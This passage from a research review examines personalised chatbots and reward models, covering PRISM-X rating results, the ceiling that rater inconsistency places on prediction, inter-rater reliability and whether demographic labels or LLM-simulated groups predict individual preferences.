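| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

The pooled version achieved three quarters of the personal version's gain in ratings, and tailoring responses to the individual added about 1.5 points out of 100. Under the researchers' model of the first choice, the personal version would beat the pooled one in about 53% of direct contests, a lead at the edge of statistical significance. When people ranked the chatbots after the full conversations, the difference between the two could easily have been due to chance.

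The pooled version may have done well because it learned things that most people reward, which didn't require knowing who the user was. Both trained versions wrote longer first responses, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Both were also more flattering and more inclined to act as a friend, which raised ratings even after controlling for length. But with length controlled, the personal version kept a clear lead over the unmodified one, while the pooled version's lead shrank more. Personalization therefore seems to have done more than make responses longer.

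Individual taste may be stronger than the small gain from personalisation suggests, because PRISM contains only about 49 scores per rater, many of them for responses from obviously poor chatbots. People's tastes may also have changed over the two years. Among those who returned, daily use of chatbots rose from 5% to 32%. But 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how a chatbot should behave still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence of stability, although people's choices can change while their stated preferences stay the same.

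The chatbot that received only demographic labels, such as age, gender and employment status, did badly. Its conversations had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 when the description included a summary of the person's preferences and 65 for the personal version. However, the prompted chatbots wrote the shortest responses, and their disadvantage in the choices and rankings was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for length. The experiment shows that describing a user's demographics to Llama is a poor way to personalise it, but not that people with different labels want the same responses.

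### How repeat consistency limits prediction

Raters don't always make the same choice twice, which limits how well any information about them can predict their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people preferred the same response again after three days in 68% of comparisons.

Suppose a rater has a favourite in every pair but picks it only with probability p, because she sometimes skims or misreads. She will make the same choice twice with probability

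repeat consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

A rater with a repeat consistency of 68% picks the response she favours 80% of the time (p = 0.8). Someone who knew all her favourites would therefore predict 80% of her choices correctly, which is the highest accuracy possible.

Suppose instead that she is certain about 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Her repeat consistency is again 68%, but the best possible accuracy is also 68%, which is the 36% plus half of the other 64%. The ceiling on accuracy therefore lies between 68% and 80%, depending on how her noise is spread across the pairs.

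The ceiling on variance explained is the same in both cases. If choices are evenly balanced overall,

highest possible R² = 2 × repeat consistency − 1 = 0.36

Response quality, demographic labels and individual taste would together account for that 36%, and the other 64% would be noise. Since the 68% could easily be off by ten points, the ceiling could be anywhere from 16% to 56%. People could also answer "about the same". If the researchers counted that as a change of mind, the 68% understates how consistent people were.

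Shared preferences can account for much of the accuracy that a model can achieve. In the same study, a reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences for people whose choices were not in its training data. It used information such as how well a response was written and whether it made unwarranted assumptions about the user. People repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time, which puts the maximum accuracy between 74% and 85%. Knowing more about each person's taste could therefore add about 1 to 12 percentage points, though the 73.9% figure comes from only 46 comparisons.

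People can be inconsistent even within one sitting. In *PRISM-X*, people ranked their highest-rated conversation first, out of four, in 68.8% of trials. This isn't a true repeat test, because rating and ranking are different tasks. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time when given the four conversations and the rater's demographics, values and stated preferences. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, and something like 69% is a better benchmark for further progress than 100%.

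Repeated items are easy to add to a study. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving raters some items twice to check how carefully they work. It finds that this can be more informative than comparing their answers with an expert's, especially when opinion is almost evenly split, because about half of careful raters would then disagree with the expert anyway.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistently people judged harmful content. Inconsistent raters tended to judge content as less harmful. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so noise can distort aggregate results as well as individual judgments.

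### Reading and listening to PRISM responses

Agreement between people also indicates how much taste and noise there is in ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges from PRISM's unguided conversations, each with two responses. They assigned 94 Americans to either read the responses or hear them in a computer voice. Each person scored the responses to about 20 prompts on PRISM's scale from 1 to 100, so each response received about nine scores as text and about nine as audio.

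The intraclass correlation for responses was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, a difference that could be due to chance. About 24% of the variance in the text scores therefore came from differences between responses that raters agreed on. The other 76% included differences in how strict raters were, group differences, individual taste and noise.

This figure also shows why developers need several raters. If single scores have an ICC of r, the average of k people's scores has a reliability of

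k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When individual raters' scores correlate at 0.24, the average of nine raters' scores has a reliability of 0.74. If a developer collects only one score per response, that score has a reliability of 0.24.

The 24% describes scores, including differences in raters' strictness, while the 36% ceiling describes choices between responses of a different kind. Subtracting one from the other therefore would not give the share due to taste.

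Broukhim and colleagues also found that the response with the higher average score was the same for readers and listeners on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. They conclude that hearing a response changes people's preferences in ways that depend on the prompt.

Some of these reversals must be noise. An average of nine scores can be fairly reliable for judging which responses are good overall but unreliable for judging which of two similar responses is better. Comparing the readers with a second group would show how often the favourite changes anyway. But noise alone is unlikely to explain one pattern. When a prompt made sense only with the preceding message, the favourite changed in 68% of cases, whereas two panels choosing at random would disagree about half the time. For prompts that stood alone, it changed in 35% of cases.

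Circumstances such as the order of the responses add variation to ratings that has nothing to do with who the rater is. In both forms, people gave slightly higher scores to whichever response came second. Since the order was random, someone with a weak preference might have chosen the other response if the order had been reversed.

### Testing the case for demographic labels

Defenders of demographic data can fairly argue that rating noise makes a label's share of the variance look smaller. If only 36% of the variance in choices is stable, a label that explains 1% of all the variance explains about 3% of the stable part. The 3% figure is still small, but it better measures how much people's lasting preferences differ by group.

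Defenders also argue that the labels are too coarse. "Christian" covers people with very different beliefs, and more detailed labels might predict their choices better. The evidence for this is weak so far. Verhoeven and colleagues found that PRISM's detailed information about raters was only modestly predictive. Orlikowski and colleagues combined age, gender, race and education and couldn't predict new people's ratings any better. More detailed labels also describe fewer people each and eventually identify individuals, so a gain from them counts as demographic only if it carries over to people the model hasn't encountered.

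Asking raters about their attitudes seems more promising. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism ratings in which task-related attitudes mattered more than demographics. This supports collecting better background data, but it doesn't make age and gender good predictors.

The argument that minority samples are small is stronger. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* reused three of the five tasks and dropped every racial category except Asian, Black and white because too few raters belonged to the others. Each text had six ratings on average, so even the retained groups often had very few ratings of the same text.

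Average accuracy can hide a large effect in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of raters and its label improves predictions for its members by 10 points, overall accuracy rises by half a point. Ryan and colleagues' test could not have detected so small a change. So these studies provide no evidence of distinctive preferences in small groups, but they can't rule them out. Testing for such preferences would require recruiting many more people from these groups and having them judge the same responses as everyone else.

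Demographic effects might also appear only in combinations of labels, such as older Black women. In DICES, adding combinations hardly improved predictions of safety ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues found gains for unique profiles, but those profiles also identify individual raters, which explains the gains at least as well as effects of label combinations do.

The evidence that demographic labels matter is better for particular topics. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research showing stronger effects when the text concerns the rater's own group, such as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. Averaging over thousands of ordinary emails and tweets would dilute such effects.

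The chat studies offer only a partial test. Ryan and colleagues selected prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation, where labels should have been more likely to help, but the labels helped only some of the models. In *PRISM-X*, the trained chatbots' advantage didn't differ significantly between conversations on controversial subjects and other conversations. Neither study examined, for example, how religious and non-religious people choose between replies about religion.

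The last argument is that a label can predict individuals poorly and still describe a group's average. This is arithmetically correct, and Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that models might predict a group's spread of ratings better than an individual's ratings. But the average still has to be measured or estimated, and asking a language model to answer as a member of the group is cheaper than asking the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested how well this substitute works.

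The researchers asked 23 open models to rate the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness of texts, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. They then measured how closely the predicted spread of ratings matched the real ratings from people with that profile. Without a profile, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of white and college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved the predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. This loss of accuracy for minority groups was greatest for offensiveness, where profiles with two labels made it worse. The loss appeared only in models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use.

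In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive they found an angry comment about men who make laws on women's bodies. All four men rated it near the middle of the scale. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one gave it a middle rating and one found it very offensive. The men's and women's averages were identical. When the researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its prediction on "not offensive at all", missing the woman who found the comment very offensive. With four people in each group, the difference in spread could be chance, but the example shows how an average can hide disagreement within a group.

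These failures suggest that a developer can't replace missing minority raters by adding a demographic label to a prompt. They don't weaken the case for collecting ratings from the groups themselves, because the failures are in the models' predictions about those groups.

Data on individual raters can also help describe a population. Orlikowski and colleagues found that, on texts that divided people, models given rater identifiers reproduced the real spread of ratings better than models given demographic labels. A set of well-documented individuals may therefore represent disagreement better than a set of demographic groups. But researchers still need demographic labels to check whether those individuals resemble the population, and to reweight their answers if they don't.
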